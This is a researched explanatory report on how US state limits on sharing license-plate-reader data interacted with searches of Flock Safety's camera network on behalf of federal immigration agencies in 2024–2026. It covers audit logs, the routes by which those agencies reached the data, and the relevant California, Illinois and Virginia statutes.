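# State limits on sharing license-plate data and the immigration searches of Flock cameras

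## Plate readers, Flock's network and the searches revealed in 2025

Automated license-plate readers (ALPRs, or plate readers) are cameras that photograph each passing vehicle and store its plate number, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Several US states restrict which agencies their police may share this data with, or what anyone may use it for. In 2025, search logs began to show that police elsewhere had searched camera data from some of those states on behalf of federal immigration agencies. The disputes that followed center on Flock Safety (Flock), a company whose software connects the cameras of thousands of police departments.

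### What the cameras record

A single plate reader can show little more than when a car passed one location. Police with linked cameras and the right software can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks, according to *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center explainer (Seets, 2026). The technology began in Britain in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations.

Flock's cameras also capture a vehicle's make, color and distinguishing features, such as a bike rack or a bumper sticker, so an officer without a plate number can search for a white minivan with stickers on the back. Police can put plates on a hotlist, which triggers an alert when a camera detects one of them. But the cameras photograph everyone who drives past, so the database consists largely of the movements of people nobody suspects of anything.

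Customers decide how long to keep those records, within the limits of state law. Flock's default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when its chief executive announced a cut to seven. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, added that existing customers would keep their current retention periods, and that detectives could preserve particular records for longer in an active investigation. The 30-day default therefore applied during the searches of 2024 and 2025.

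### How separate systems became one network

Flock started in 2017 and sold first to homeowners' associations, then to police departments and other public agencies. In Washington State, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2025) found school districts and public housing authorities among the agencies with Flock systems. Customers lease the cameras and, by Flock's account, own the data. Each customer's cameras form a separate system, and an administrator at that agency decides who else may search it.

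Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by chief executive Garrett Langley, describes how agencies can share their camera data. An agency can keep its data to itself, share it with another named agency (one-to-one sharing), or share it with every agency within a chosen distance or in the same state. The widest setting, national lookup, lets an agency search the cameras of other participating agencies across the country if it opens its own to them. These searches require a complete plate number. Langley describes national lookup as a tool for investigating far-reaching crimes such as trafficking.

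The exchange appeals to small departments, which gain access to tens of thousands of cameras by giving up exclusive control of a handful. It also explains how a company with local customers came to run a nearly national system. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation that the Philadelphia Inquirer ran in August, gives Flock's own figures: more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, 20 billion plate scans a month and 140,000 active users. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 7,000 of the more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies were Flock customers by August 2026. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, reported the same month that agencies in 49 states could search and share the data.

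Flock's camera figure held up when DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, checked it. For *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), the group went through device records that a security researcher had downloaded from Flock's servers in December 2025. It counted 123,638 plate readers in service. Volunteers had by then found and mapped 115,062 of Flock's cameras on the street.

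Gibbs (2026), in *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*, reported on December 3 that Flock would lay off 28 percent of its employees after a year its founders called the "most challenging" they had faced. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April.

### Running a lookup, and the record it leaves

A lookup is a search for a plate or vehicle across the cameras of one agency or many. An officer with a login can run one without a warrant. The officer enters the plate, or in some searches a description of the vehicle, selects the cameras and the period to cover, and fills in a search reason, the entry that explains the purpose of the search. In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offense type from a list before any search, a company executive told police in California. *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* (Colwell) presents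 this requirement as a guard against prohibited uses. Langley has also promised to make a case code compulsory by the end of 2026.

The results of a search depend on which Flock tool the officer uses. *Search Types*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects police search logs, distinguishes two main tools. The Search tool finds vehicles on cameras to which the officer's agency has direct access. The Lookup tool uses the statewide or national network to list the places where cameras saw a given plate over the past 1, 7, 14 or 30 days. The officer may not get the photographs unless the cameras' owner shares directly with the officer's agency, but the list of places is more useful for finding a person.

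The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that agencies commonly searched thousands of networks across the country, even when they had no reason to think the vehicle had left the region.

Each search appears in two kinds of log. The organization audit lists searches by an agency's own users, with the officer's name, the plate, the search reason, any case number, the time and the number of cameras covered. The network audit lists searches of an agency's cameras by any agency. It has the same columns, but Flock masks the officer's name and the plate with asterisks, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. A police chief who reads the network audit can therefore learn when a department in Texas searched the town's cameras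 and what reason its officer typed, but not whom the officer was looking for. Neither log has a column for what the search found.

The stated reason is also reliable only if the officer is honest. The American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of Flock, reports that officers have run searches after entering "hehehe" as the reason, and it considers the stated reason close to worthless as a safeguard (ACLU 2026). The reason is more useful as evidence, because an officer who types "immigration" has little motive to invent it. An entry of "investigation" is less informative, since it may or may not hide another purpose.

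Plate records expire after weeks, but Flock permanently keeps an entry for each search in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered. In the spring of 2025, outsiders could therefore still recover records of searches that were almost a year old.

### The Danville log

Researchers who asked to remain anonymous used a public-records request to get the network audit log of the police department in Danville, a small city in eastern Illinois. They gave it to 404 Media, a technology news site, which published *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* on May 27, 2025. The log covered June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025 and contained millions of searches. The researchers found more than 4,000 whose listed reasons included words linked to immigration. Local and state police had run these searches at the request of federal agencies, as an "informal" favor to them,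 or with a possible immigration focus of their own.

Searches rarely targeted Danville's cameras specifically. On March 6, 2025, Dallas police ran a series of searches with the reason "ICE+ERO" across 6,674 networks, including Danville's, with a total of 77,771 devices. Thousands of other departments would have found the same entries in their own logs if they had looked.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, had no contract with Flock, but it could ask a local officer who had a login to run a search. This was one of several routes by which immigration agencies reached the cameras. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, recalls that the ACLU's Northern California branch had described ICE making the same kind of request in 2019, to officers with access to a rival system run by Motorola.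 ICE also has many state and local officers it can ask. By August 2026 it had cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026).

The figure of 4,000 may include searches unrelated to deportation, because the keywords covered several agencies within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that do different jobs. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, polices the borders and ports of entry. Within ICE, Enforcement and Removal Operations (the "ERO" of the Dallas entries) handles deportations, while Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates crimes that cross borders, such as trafficking and smuggling. ERO's daily work is civil immigration enforcement, which means action to detain or deport a person for breaching immigration law,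 without a criminal charge. An HSI case may not involve civil enforcement at all.

Several police departments gave 404 Media explanations of this kind. Evanston, Illinois, said it had been helping Homeland Security catch a member of a nationwide retail theft ring. Glencoe, Illinois, described an informal request from HSI about a criminal matter unrelated to immigration. Logs from Virginia contain similar entries. WVTF's *Fed's hidden immigration weapon* (2025) reports a search of 81,000 cameras in April 2025 for "HSI patrol car arson". Even the word "immigration" in a log does not prove that a search was for immigration enforcement. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said its officer had typed it after a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. In Palos Heights, Illinois, an officer on a federal drug task force had entered "immigration violation", and his chief could not say what the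 search was for.

Another problem is that the log records searches, not people or cases. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety's license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) searched the same Danville audit for keywords including "287", for the 287(g) program under which ICE delegates immigration powers to local police, and found over 4,800 matches between July 2024 and April 2025. These included 39 searches that police in Cartersville, Georgia, ran for HSI in the month before a raid on an alleged human-trafficking organization. One investigation may therefore account for dozens of entries.

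But HSI's criminal mandate does not rule out an immigration purpose for the searches that name it. The same Atlanta outlet cites a 2019 report by the National Immigrant Justice Center, which found that HSI had enabled mass deportations in President Trump's first term. The dates also suggest a link to immigration enforcement. All the entries that explicitly gave "immigration" as the reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The Barbed Wire (2025) counted 307 Texas searches in these records and found that most of those before that month related to HSI; at least 180 of the 307 came afterwards. In Doraville, Georgia, police ran four searches with the reason "ICE" on January 31, days after ICE had begun arresting immigrants in the city.

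The most useful testimony is Flock's own June 2025 statement, in which Langley denied that ICE had a "back door" and gave examples of local police working with HSI on serious crime, including a child sex-trafficking case in Taylor, Michigan. But he also acknowledged that Flock had discovered agencies outside Illinois "using impermissible search reasons to access Illinois data". So by the company's own reading of its records, some of the searches were of the kind that Illinois had prohibited. The Danville log is not enough to determine how many.

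### Who breaks the law?

Illinois bars the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Somebody has probably broken that law, but it is hard to say who. Danville's police chief, Chris Yates, told 404 Media that the records did not indicate that his department was running searches for ICE. The mayor said that "what is being alleged is not happening". That may well be true of Danville's own officers, but the complaint was about officers elsewhere who had searched Danville's cameras.

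Those officers answer to the laws of their own states, which may permit what Illinois prohibits. Some states encourage it. Georgia law, for example, requires every sheriff to apply for a 287(g) agreement. The Illinois department is subject to Illinois law, but it only left a sharing setting switched on, possibly months before the search. ICE made a request to a colleague in another state. Flock ran the system that carried the search, and since January 2024 it had required outside agencies to attest that they would follow the Illinois rules when using Illinois data. Flock says that cooperation with federal agencies is "a local decision".

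Some states have a recipient rule, which limits the agencies that may receive plate data, while others have a purpose rule, which limits what the data may be used for. California has a recipient rule, which Flock reads as a ban on any sharing across the state border. A department there breaks the rule when it gives an outside agency access to its cameras, whatever that agency searches for. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reported that California police had shared data this way, and that some of the out-of-state agencies had then searched it for ICE. Illinois has a purpose rule that prohibits immigration uses. Under such a rule, sharing with a department in Texas may be lawful until an officer there runs a search for a forbidden reason, which can happen without any further action by anyone in Illinois.

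Flock has always responded to this difficulty by saying that its customers are in charge. Asked some years ago whether police could use the system for immigration purposes, Langley replied that they could wherever state law allowed it, and that Flock "would not be in a position to stop them". But the officer running a search and the camera being searched may be in different states with different laws. Stanley also objects that a town that shares its data nationally can no longer decide how it is used, because anyone with access can pass the results to ICE. Flock can fairly point out that sharing is voluntary and that a department can withdraw at any time. Evanston's police cut off out-of-state access, but only after records showed at least seven ICE searches of the city's cameras.

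## How immigration agencies reached plate data held by local police

When Evanston's police cut off out-of-state departments, they closed only some of the routes by which federal immigration agencies reached local cameras. The agencies used sharing that a police department had granted to them by name, national lookup, local officers who searched on their behalf, a local officer's login, and a federal hotlist that Flock's software checks automatically. A single search could combine two of these. For example, an officer in Florida who ran a plate for ICE typically used national lookup. The routes still need separate treatment because a different person makes the decision in each, and the cameras' owner sees something different in its records.

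### Sharing with the Border Patrol by name

One-to-one sharing can begin when an outside agency requests access through its own Flock account. An administrator at the department with the cameras accepts or declines. If the administrator accepts, the outside agency can search those cameras without asking again. The department can see which organizations have direct access in a Network Sharing report and can find searches of its cameras in the network audit. Some departments also publish the list of organizations on a "transparency portal", a public web page that Flock maintains for them.

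A federal agency can use this route only if it has a Flock account. In August 2025, the Denver television station 9NEWS reported, from public records, that police in Loveland, Colorado, were sharing their cameras with the Border Patrol. Flock first responded that the Border Patrol was neither a customer nor part of the nationwide network, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*. The company described a one-to-one arrangement between the two agencies and said it was still looking into how and when the sharing had begun. But 9NEWS later found that Flock had given the Border Patrol an account that let its agents request access from any local department (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2025).

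Some departments refused such requests. Steven Gassert, a police lieutenant in Twin Falls, Idaho, told the Idaho Capital Sun that the FBI and immigration authorities ask for access to his department's system every week, "and we deny it every week". Termite (2026) found in *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* that other agencies had still run hundreds of immigration searches on the city's cameras.

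### The CBP and HSI pilots

The Loveland arrangement was part of Flock's wider work with federal agencies. On August 25, 2025, Langley (2025) acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that Flock had run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI to help combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He conceded that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and said Flock had paused all its federal pilots the week before.

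Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had his staff question Flock. In a letter to Langley that October, Wyden (2025) reported that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had also had access. Flock told his office that customers "were inaccurately informed that Flock did not have any relationship with DHS" and blamed internal miscommunication. Police chiefs had relied on that assurance when they chose their sharing settings. By August 2025, 75 percent of Flock's police customers had enrolled in national lookup. Wyden thought the assurance and the requirement to share data in order to search were likely reasons the figure was so high.

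Flock told Wyden only that the pilots had been "briefly active" earlier in the year, but logs from Washington State contain Border Patrol searches from at least May 9 to August 24, 2025, the day before Langley's statement.

During those months the Border Patrol could search Flock cameras across the country, not only those of a few willing departments. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* drew on data from three police departments, one of which told the site it had not known it was sharing with CBP. Miller's (2025) *Giannoulias*, a post on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax, quotes figures from Boulder, Colorado, that show at least 118 CBP searches between May 13 and June 13, each covering at least 6,315 networks and 82,000 devices.

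Boulder's police had no agreement with the Border Patrol, according to the City of Boulder's *Flock Safety* page. But they took part in national lookup until June 2025, when they switched it off so that only agencies under Colorado law could search their data. National lookup is also the only plausible explanation for the size of the searches. Departments grant one-to-one access individually, and it is hard to believe that more than 6,000 had granted it to the Border Patrol by mid-May. Langley came close to confirming this when he promised that "moving forward" Flock would not add federal users to statewide or nationwide lookup.

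The number of searches is still in dispute. Flock told Wyden that CBP had run about 200 searches and HSI about 175. University of Washington researchers reported thousands of Border Patrol searches in that state alone. Part of the gap may come from how searches are counted. One national search leaves an entry in the log of every agency it covers, so 200 searches in 17 logs would produce 3,400 entries. But Boulder's 118 searches come from one log and one month, and the Washington researchers found that Border Patrol searches increased over the summer and peaked in July and August. The figure of 200 is probably too low unless Flock was counting something narrower than the entries in its own logs.

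Flock also said it was unaware of any immigration-related searches by the two agencies, according to an Associated Press story that Denver7 carried. That is difficult to reconcile with the Washington logs, in which some Border Patrol users typed "immigration" as their reason for searching. Others gave reasons that suggest criminal cases, such as "narcotics trafficking" or "money laundering", or typed "targeting" or only "USBP". In Illinois, the secretary of state's office found in August that CBP had accessed plate data there too.

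Flock later told Wyden's office that the pilots had ended. Neither ICE nor CBP ultimately had a contract with the company, according to the Washington Examiner.

### The Washington State records

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (October 2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, provides the best evidence on how local departments' plate data became exposed to immigration agencies. In July 2025, the center's researchers filed public-records requests with 48 Washington agencies known to use Flock, asking each for its organization audit, network audit and sharing settings. They based their conclusions on records from 31 agencies. By comparing the settings with the audits, they could tell which agencies had searched a department's cameras and whether the department had given those agencies access by name.

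Police departments in Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to hand over their network audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because nobody on their staff had reviewed them. Whatever the legal merits of that argument, the admission is damaging because Flock has answered concerns about sharing by saying that customers can audit their own systems.

At least eight agencies had enabled one-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025: the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. Six of them released their network audits, and all six logs contained Border Patrol searches. The researchers also found Border Patrol searches in the logs of ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized them: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg,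 Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton. The Border Patrol also searched data from the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, whose sharing settings the center had not yet received, bringing the number of agencies whose data it is known to have searched to 17.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights calls the ten cases "back door" access but does not determine how it came about. Flock might have given the Border Patrol access to every camera on the system, or the departments might have enabled national lookup without realizing that it included a federal agency. The records did not show whether any department had enabled it.

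The center's own data suggest that Border Patrol gained access through national lookup. Renton's sharing report listed 91 organizations whose cameras its officers could search directly, but the department's organization audit recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. Only members can search the national pool, so Renton had almost certainly joined. Police in Olympia and Mount Vernon shared only with agencies in Washington, and their logs from January to July contain no Border Patrol searches. If the agency had hidden access to every camera, its searches should have appeared in those logs too.

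This explanation partly clears Flock, since the ten departments had probably switched on the setting that exposed their data. But they had done so to exchange data with other police, while Flock was telling customers that it had no relationship with DHS. An administrator who checked the Network Sharing report would also have found nothing wrong, since Renton's and Prosser's reports listed no out-of-state or federal organizations.

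Even a police department that had shared its plate data with a specific federal agency could not always see that it had done so. A detailed report from the Yakima police shows that sharing with the Border Patrol and HSI began at 6:03 p.m. on May 19, 2025. A shorter report of the same date and another from August 30 omit both agencies.

### A lookup from Indiana that reached Twin Falls

Thousands of state and local departments remained in national lookup after Flock removed federal users. At 1:42 p.m. on May 3, 2026, the Indiana State Police ran a national lookup for a plate and gave the reason as "Immigration (civil/administrative)". The software checked the plate against hundreds of camera networks, including the Twin Falls police network.

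Nobody in Twin Falls approved the search or had a chance to stop it. Gassert told Termite that the system checks whether each agency has the plate and, if the agency's cameras have recorded it, passes the information on automatically. The search left an entry in the Twin Falls network audit. An activist group, DeFlock Idaho, later obtained the audits, which listed at least 631 immigration-related searches in March, May and June of 2026 by agencies including the police in Lawrenceville, Georgia, and the sheriff's office in Bay County, Florida.

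The Indiana entry is clearer than most in the Danville log. Its wording appears to come from the list of offense types that Flock made mandatory in December 2025, which has separate options for civil and criminal immigration matters. The officer chose the civil option. The entry does not show whether ICE had asked for the search or the Indiana police ran it for their own purposes.

Idaho law allows police to search plate-reader data only to investigate crimes and traffic accidents or to find missing or endangered people. Twin Falls has also had a policy against involvement in immigration cases for more than 30 years. In Gassert's view, such rules bind him and his colleagues, while officers in Arizona or California follow their own state's law. His department left national lookup on July 22, two days after the newspaper asked about the searches. He said these particular searches were not the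 reason.

### Reaching a network and returning a record

Gassert also said that none of the immigration searches had returned any data from Twin Falls. That is easy to believe, because a lookup reaches a camera network whenever the software checks its records for the plate, but returns a record only if one of the network's cameras photographed the vehicle during the period searched. An officer who checks thousands of networks for one car will find nothing in nearly all of them, since few cars have been in more than a handful of those towns in the past month.

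The audits document only the first of these events. The 631 entries show that outside agencies included Twin Falls in searches for immigration purposes 631 times. They do not show whether anyone located a driver there, because the audits omit results. Any results an officer saved are with the agency that ran the search, and each agency decides how long to keep them.

Local officials have an interest in emphasizing the difference between searching a city's data and finding a car in it, and some of the reporting on Flock has been careless about that difference. Aspen Journalism reported more carefully on Glenwood Springs, Colorado, where an inspection of the logs found that 78 outside agencies, among them the Border Patrol, had "included the city's data" in immigration-related searches. The police there responded by ending all their sharing, without waiting to learn whether any search had found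 a car.

A single match among 5,000 networks is enough for ICE to find the person it is looking for, and a town that takes part in national lookup has agreed in advance to supply any match it has. Gassert accepted that if the Twin Falls cameras had recorded one of the plates, the system would have sent the sighting to the agency that asked. The city's data stayed in Idaho because its cameras had not recorded those plates, not because of its policy.

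### Local officers who search for ICE

The route first revealed in the Danville log requires no federal account or special setting. A federal agent asks a local officer to run a plate, and the officer searches the cameras the local department can access. The cameras' owner sees the local department's name in the network audit, but sees the federal agency's involvement only if the officer mentions it in the search reason.

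On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks, giving the reason as "ICE". Each covered slightly more than the previous 24 hours, which suggests the person was trying to find a vehicle's current location. The searches appeared in the network audits of at least ten other Washington agencies. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights believes they almost certainly violated Keep Washington Working, the state's non-cooperation law, because immigration enforcement is ICE's main function. That inference is reasonable, though the one-word entry doesn't rule out a criminal case. Washington had no statute specifically on plate readers until the legislature passed one in 2026.

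Federal agents can request a search without knowing an officer personally. In June 2025, according to the blog DivestSPD, agents from HSI and other agencies emailed law-enforcement mailing lists to ask for a Flock search, and officers from several departments in western Washington complied. The center's researchers also found searches by Kent police labeled "HSI assist" and by Richland police labeled "HSI Investigation - Intel".

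HSI also investigates crimes, which makes entries like these, like the Danville log, hard to interpret. By 2025, though, the criminal explanation had become less likely, and an HSI agent who asked for a favor that summer may well have been working on an immigration case. The center cites reports that the government had diverted some 90 percent of HSI's investigative staff to help with deportations. 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* reports that more than ten thousand employees were reassigned.

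In some places local officers can act on immigration cases themselves. In August 2025 Florida's governor enrolled nearly 800 officers of the state's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission in the 287(g) program. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that the January 2026 network audit of Ball State University in Indiana contained 38 searches by the commission's officers for reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." Each search covered more than 5,000 networks. State police from Nebraska, Tennessee and Texas also ran immigration searches that reached the campus cameras that month. The true number of such searches is higher, because a customer's audit lists only searches that covered its own cameras. The Barbed Wire had pointed out the same limitation in the Danville data.

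This happened five months after Flock paused the federal pilots. The Institute for Justice, a group of lawyers critical of plate readers, had predicted in its statement *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that the pause would "do very little". The prediction was right for this route. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that the growth of 287(g) had made the question of federal access "almost moot". Flock replied that its product blocks immigration searches where the law forbids cooperation, and that elsewhere its customers decide.

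In a broader defense of the company, Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, argued in a letter to Wyden that the number of "credibly alleged abuses" across 6,000 communities was statistically negligible, as Hansen-White (2025) reported for the Oregon radio station KLCC. This argument is weak partly because outsiders learn of an improper search only when the officer has typed a candid reason. More importantly, most of the Florida searches would not count as abuses, because the officers were doing what their state wanted, even though they used cameras that belonged to towns in other states.

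*ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE was still reaching the network through local police in late November 2026. About three dozen members of Congress had complained about this to ICE's acting director in October. Asked about ICE, a Flock spokesperson said Flock was the only major plate-reader company without a DHS contract. However, an agency can get searches without a contract by asking local officers to run them.

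### A federal agent on a detective's login

The police chief of Palos Heights, Illinois, had been unable to explain his department's "immigration violation" entry to 404 Media, and his officer turned out not to have made it. Police in Oak Park, another Chicago suburb, began auditing their own Flock system in the summer of 2025. They found that a Palos Heights police account had searched Oak Park's data 28 times that January, listing "immigration violation" as the reason, according to the Wednesday Journal, the local newspaper.

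The Chicago investigative outlet Unraveled then obtained a group chat through a public-records request. It showed that a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent who served on a task force with a Palos Heights detective had run the searches on the detective's login, which the agent called "my mistake". The chief, Mike Yott, confirmed this. He said the detective had shared his password with a federal partner during an unrelated investigation, and that the department had since disciplined him, changed its passwords and given its officers more security training. 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* adds that the detective did not know of the searches.

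Oak Park could not have learned from its network audit that a DEA agent was behind the searches, because they appeared under the name of an Illinois police department. Blocking every agency outside Illinois would not have stopped them. A rule that barred only ICE and CBP from receiving plate data would not have covered the agent either, since he worked for the DEA, which investigates drug crime. The searches attracted attention because the agent gave an honest reason for them.

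Similar cases occurred outside Palos Heights. Loveland's police admitted that they had let the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives use their account for ICE-related searches, and Denver then cut off Loveland's access to its cameras. Boulder had already limited its sharing to agencies in Colorado, but Boulder Reporting Lab pointed out that these numbered more than 90 and included Loveland. Wyden refers to several cases in which local police gave federal agents their passwords.

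### Alerts from ICE's own list

Police can also help ICE find a car without running any search. Many departments allow Flock to compare every plate their cameras read with hotlists, such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person", from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, reported for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that one of these lists is used to target immigrants on ICE's behalf.

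Only ICE may enter records in the "Immigration Violator" file, while local agencies add and remove the plates on the other NCIC lists. According to the NCIC operating manual, the file covers people deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes, and foreign-born people who have violated some part of immigration law. ICE can add a plate if it has reasonable grounds to believe the person may be driving that vehicle. Some records are based on administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge.

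Once an administrator at the local department selects the file from a drop-down menu, the software alerts the department whenever one of its cameras reads a plate on ICE's list. Flock told EFF that ICE receives no alert. However, the local officers may call ICE or stop the car, especially if their department has a 287(g) agreement.

Residents are least likely to notice this route because no outside agency runs a search, so there is no search reason to question. Each department knows which lists it has chosen, but many disclose only that they use NCIC hotlists. EFF sent public-records requests to dozens of agencies and had documents from 13 when it published its findings in June 2026. Some had enabled the immigration file and others had left it off. Police in Akron, Ohio, and Abington, Massachusetts, refused to disclose their selections. The police department in Sparks, Nevada, listed immigration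 enforcement as a prohibited use of its cameras on its transparency portal, but its records showed that it subscribed to ICE's file.

EFF contends that a department that uses the file is by definition enforcing immigration law. That is a little too simple, because some people in the file have returned after deportation for serious crimes. Returning is itself a federal crime, so an alert may lead to a criminal arrest. An administrator may also have selected every topic on the menu without considering this one. But the file also includes people whom ICE wants only for civil violations, and a department that receives those alerts is watching for them around the clock, whether or not anyone there intended it.

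## What the state laws forbade

Whether any of these routes broke state law depended on which state the cameras were in. California restricted who could receive plate data, Illinois restricted the purposes for which it could be shared, and Virginia's 2025 act did both. Washington and New York relied on non-cooperation laws, which restrict police help with civil immigration enforcement in general and can cover plate data without naming it. Illinois also had such a law, the TRUST Act.

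| Law | In force from | Kind of rule | Penalty or remedy in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 34 | January 1, 2016 | Recipient rule | Lawsuits by people harmed |
| Illinois, plate-reader law | January 1, 2024 | Purpose rule, with a written declaration | None |
| Illinois, TRUST Act | August 28, 2017 (amended 2021) | Non-cooperation law | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Virginia, 2025 act | July 1, 2025 | Purpose rule and recipient rule | Criminal penalty; exclusion of evidence |
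| Washington, Keep Washington Working Act | May 21, 2019 | Non-cooperation law | None in the rules for police |
| New York, Executive Order 170 | September 15, 2017 | Non-cooperation rule for state employees | None |

### California's limit on recipients

Under California Civil Code section 1798.90.55, which SB 34 added in 2015, a public agency may not "sell, share, or transfer" plate-reader information to anyone but another public agency, and even then only where other law allows it. A department that gives a forbidden recipient access to its cameras breaks the rule whatever the purpose, even if the recipient is looking for a kidnapped child.

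Whether police may share the data therefore depends largely on who counts as a public agency. Civil Code section 1798.90.5 defines the term as "the state, any city, county, or city and county", together with their agencies and subdivisions, including police. The definition doesn't mention the federal government or other states. California's attorney general takes "the state" to mean California, a reading that the city of El Cajon disputes in court. If he is right, police in Sacramento may share with police in San Diego but not with police in Reno, Nevada. Another law may still forbid sharing within California.

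The sharing ban applies only to public agencies, but other parts of the law also cover a homeowners' association that owns Flock cameras. According to the legislative digest of California's *SB 34* (2015), anyone who operates a plate-reader system must keep the data secure and adopt a usage and privacy policy, and those who only use such a system have similar duties. Section 1798.90.52 of the California Civil Code also requires operators to record who looked at the data, when and for what purpose, and to use the data only for the purposes listed in their own policies, so each operator writes its own purpose limits. SB 34 does not require an outside agency to sign anything.

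Flock's position under the law is less certain. The sharing ban exempts data hosting, so a department does not break it by storing records on Flock's servers. But the law defines the searchable database as an "ALPR system" and any person or company that operates it as an operator. Flock runs the database, so it plausibly has an operator's duties of its own.

Under the California Civil Code, anyone harmed by a violation can sue whoever knowingly caused the harm. A court may award at least $2,500 in damages, legal fees and, if the defendant willfully or recklessly disregarded the law, punitive damages. A driver would struggle to bring such a case over a single lookup because Flock masks the plates in the network audit, and most drivers would never learn that anyone had searched for them.

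### Illinois's limit on purposes

The Illinois legislature passed its plate-reader law in 2023 with both abortion and immigration in mind. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Feigenholtz measure creating new license plate camera privacy protections signed into law* cites the secretary of state's office as saying that, before the law, police in other states could get Illinois plate data "with little to no restrictions". A prosecutor from a state that banned abortion could have used the data to trace a patient's trip to an Illinois clinic.

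The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions* forbids camera owners and operators to "sell, share, allow access to, or transfer" plate data to any state or local jurisdiction for investigating or enforcing a law that either interferes with reproductive or other lawful health care or permits the detention or investigation of a person based on immigration status. Illinois police may still share plate data with a Texas detective who is investigating a homicide.

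Before sharing data with any out-of-state law enforcement agency, an Illinois camera owner or operator must obtain a written declaration in which the agency "expressly affirms" that it will not use the data for the forbidden purposes. Sharing without the declaration is unlawful, even in a murder case. No other law in the table requires an outside agency to sign such a declaration.

Illinois's law also covers private cameras whose owners share the data with police, so a homeowners' association that does this must comply, though California's sharing ban would not cover it. Flock probably must comply too, since the statute applies to anyone who owns a camera and Flock leases its cameras to customers. But these duties all fall on whoever shares the data. The statute does not directly forbid an officer outside Illinois to request or misuse the data, and it sets no penalty for a false declaration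 or for an Illinois department that breaks the rules.

The plate-reader law's ban concerns sharing with a "state or local jurisdiction", which ICE is not. The law also defines a law enforcement agency as one that enforces state, county or municipal laws or holds people in custody. By itself, the law would not clearly stop an Illinois department from giving ICE an account, and it would not require ICE to sign a declaration. The state relies on the TRUST Act to cover that case.

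### Virginia's combination of the two

Virginia's act took effect on July 1, 2025, too late to cover any of the searches in the Danville log. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* lists the permitted uses and makes any other use unlawful. It has no clause on immigration.

Police may search the data to investigate a suspected violation of Virginia law or a local ordinance, or to look for missing or endangered people and people associated with human trafficking. They may also receive alerts about those people, stolen vehicles, stolen plates and people with outstanding warrants. The list omits civil immigration enforcement, along with most offenses under federal law or the laws of other states. A Maryland detective investigating a Maryland burglary has no permitted purpose for a search unless the case also involves a suspected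 Virginia crime or one of the other listed purposes.

The act also limits who may receive plate data. A department may not share it with a database belonging to another state, the federal government or a private company. It may let "another law-enforcement agency" search its data if that agency follows the entire section. For this purpose, Virginia's code defines law-enforcement officers essentially as members of the state's own police forces and sheriff's offices. National lookup does not fit within these limits.

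Virginia also has the most detailed rules on vendors and record-keeping. A vendor must certify that it will share data only when the department asks it to, for a purpose the act allows, and must promptly tell the department about third-party requests unless the law forbids it. Anyone running a search must enter its specific purpose, the type of offense if it is for a criminal investigation, and any associated call or case number. Departments must delete most plate records after 21 days and keep the search records for two years. They must audit their systems at least every 30 days and report annually to the State Police on their searches, any unauthorized use, and the other agencies that have access.

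But the act exempts the search records from Virginia's freedom of information law. A public-records request like the one that produced the Danville log can therefore fail in Virginia, so the public has to rely on what departments report about themselves.

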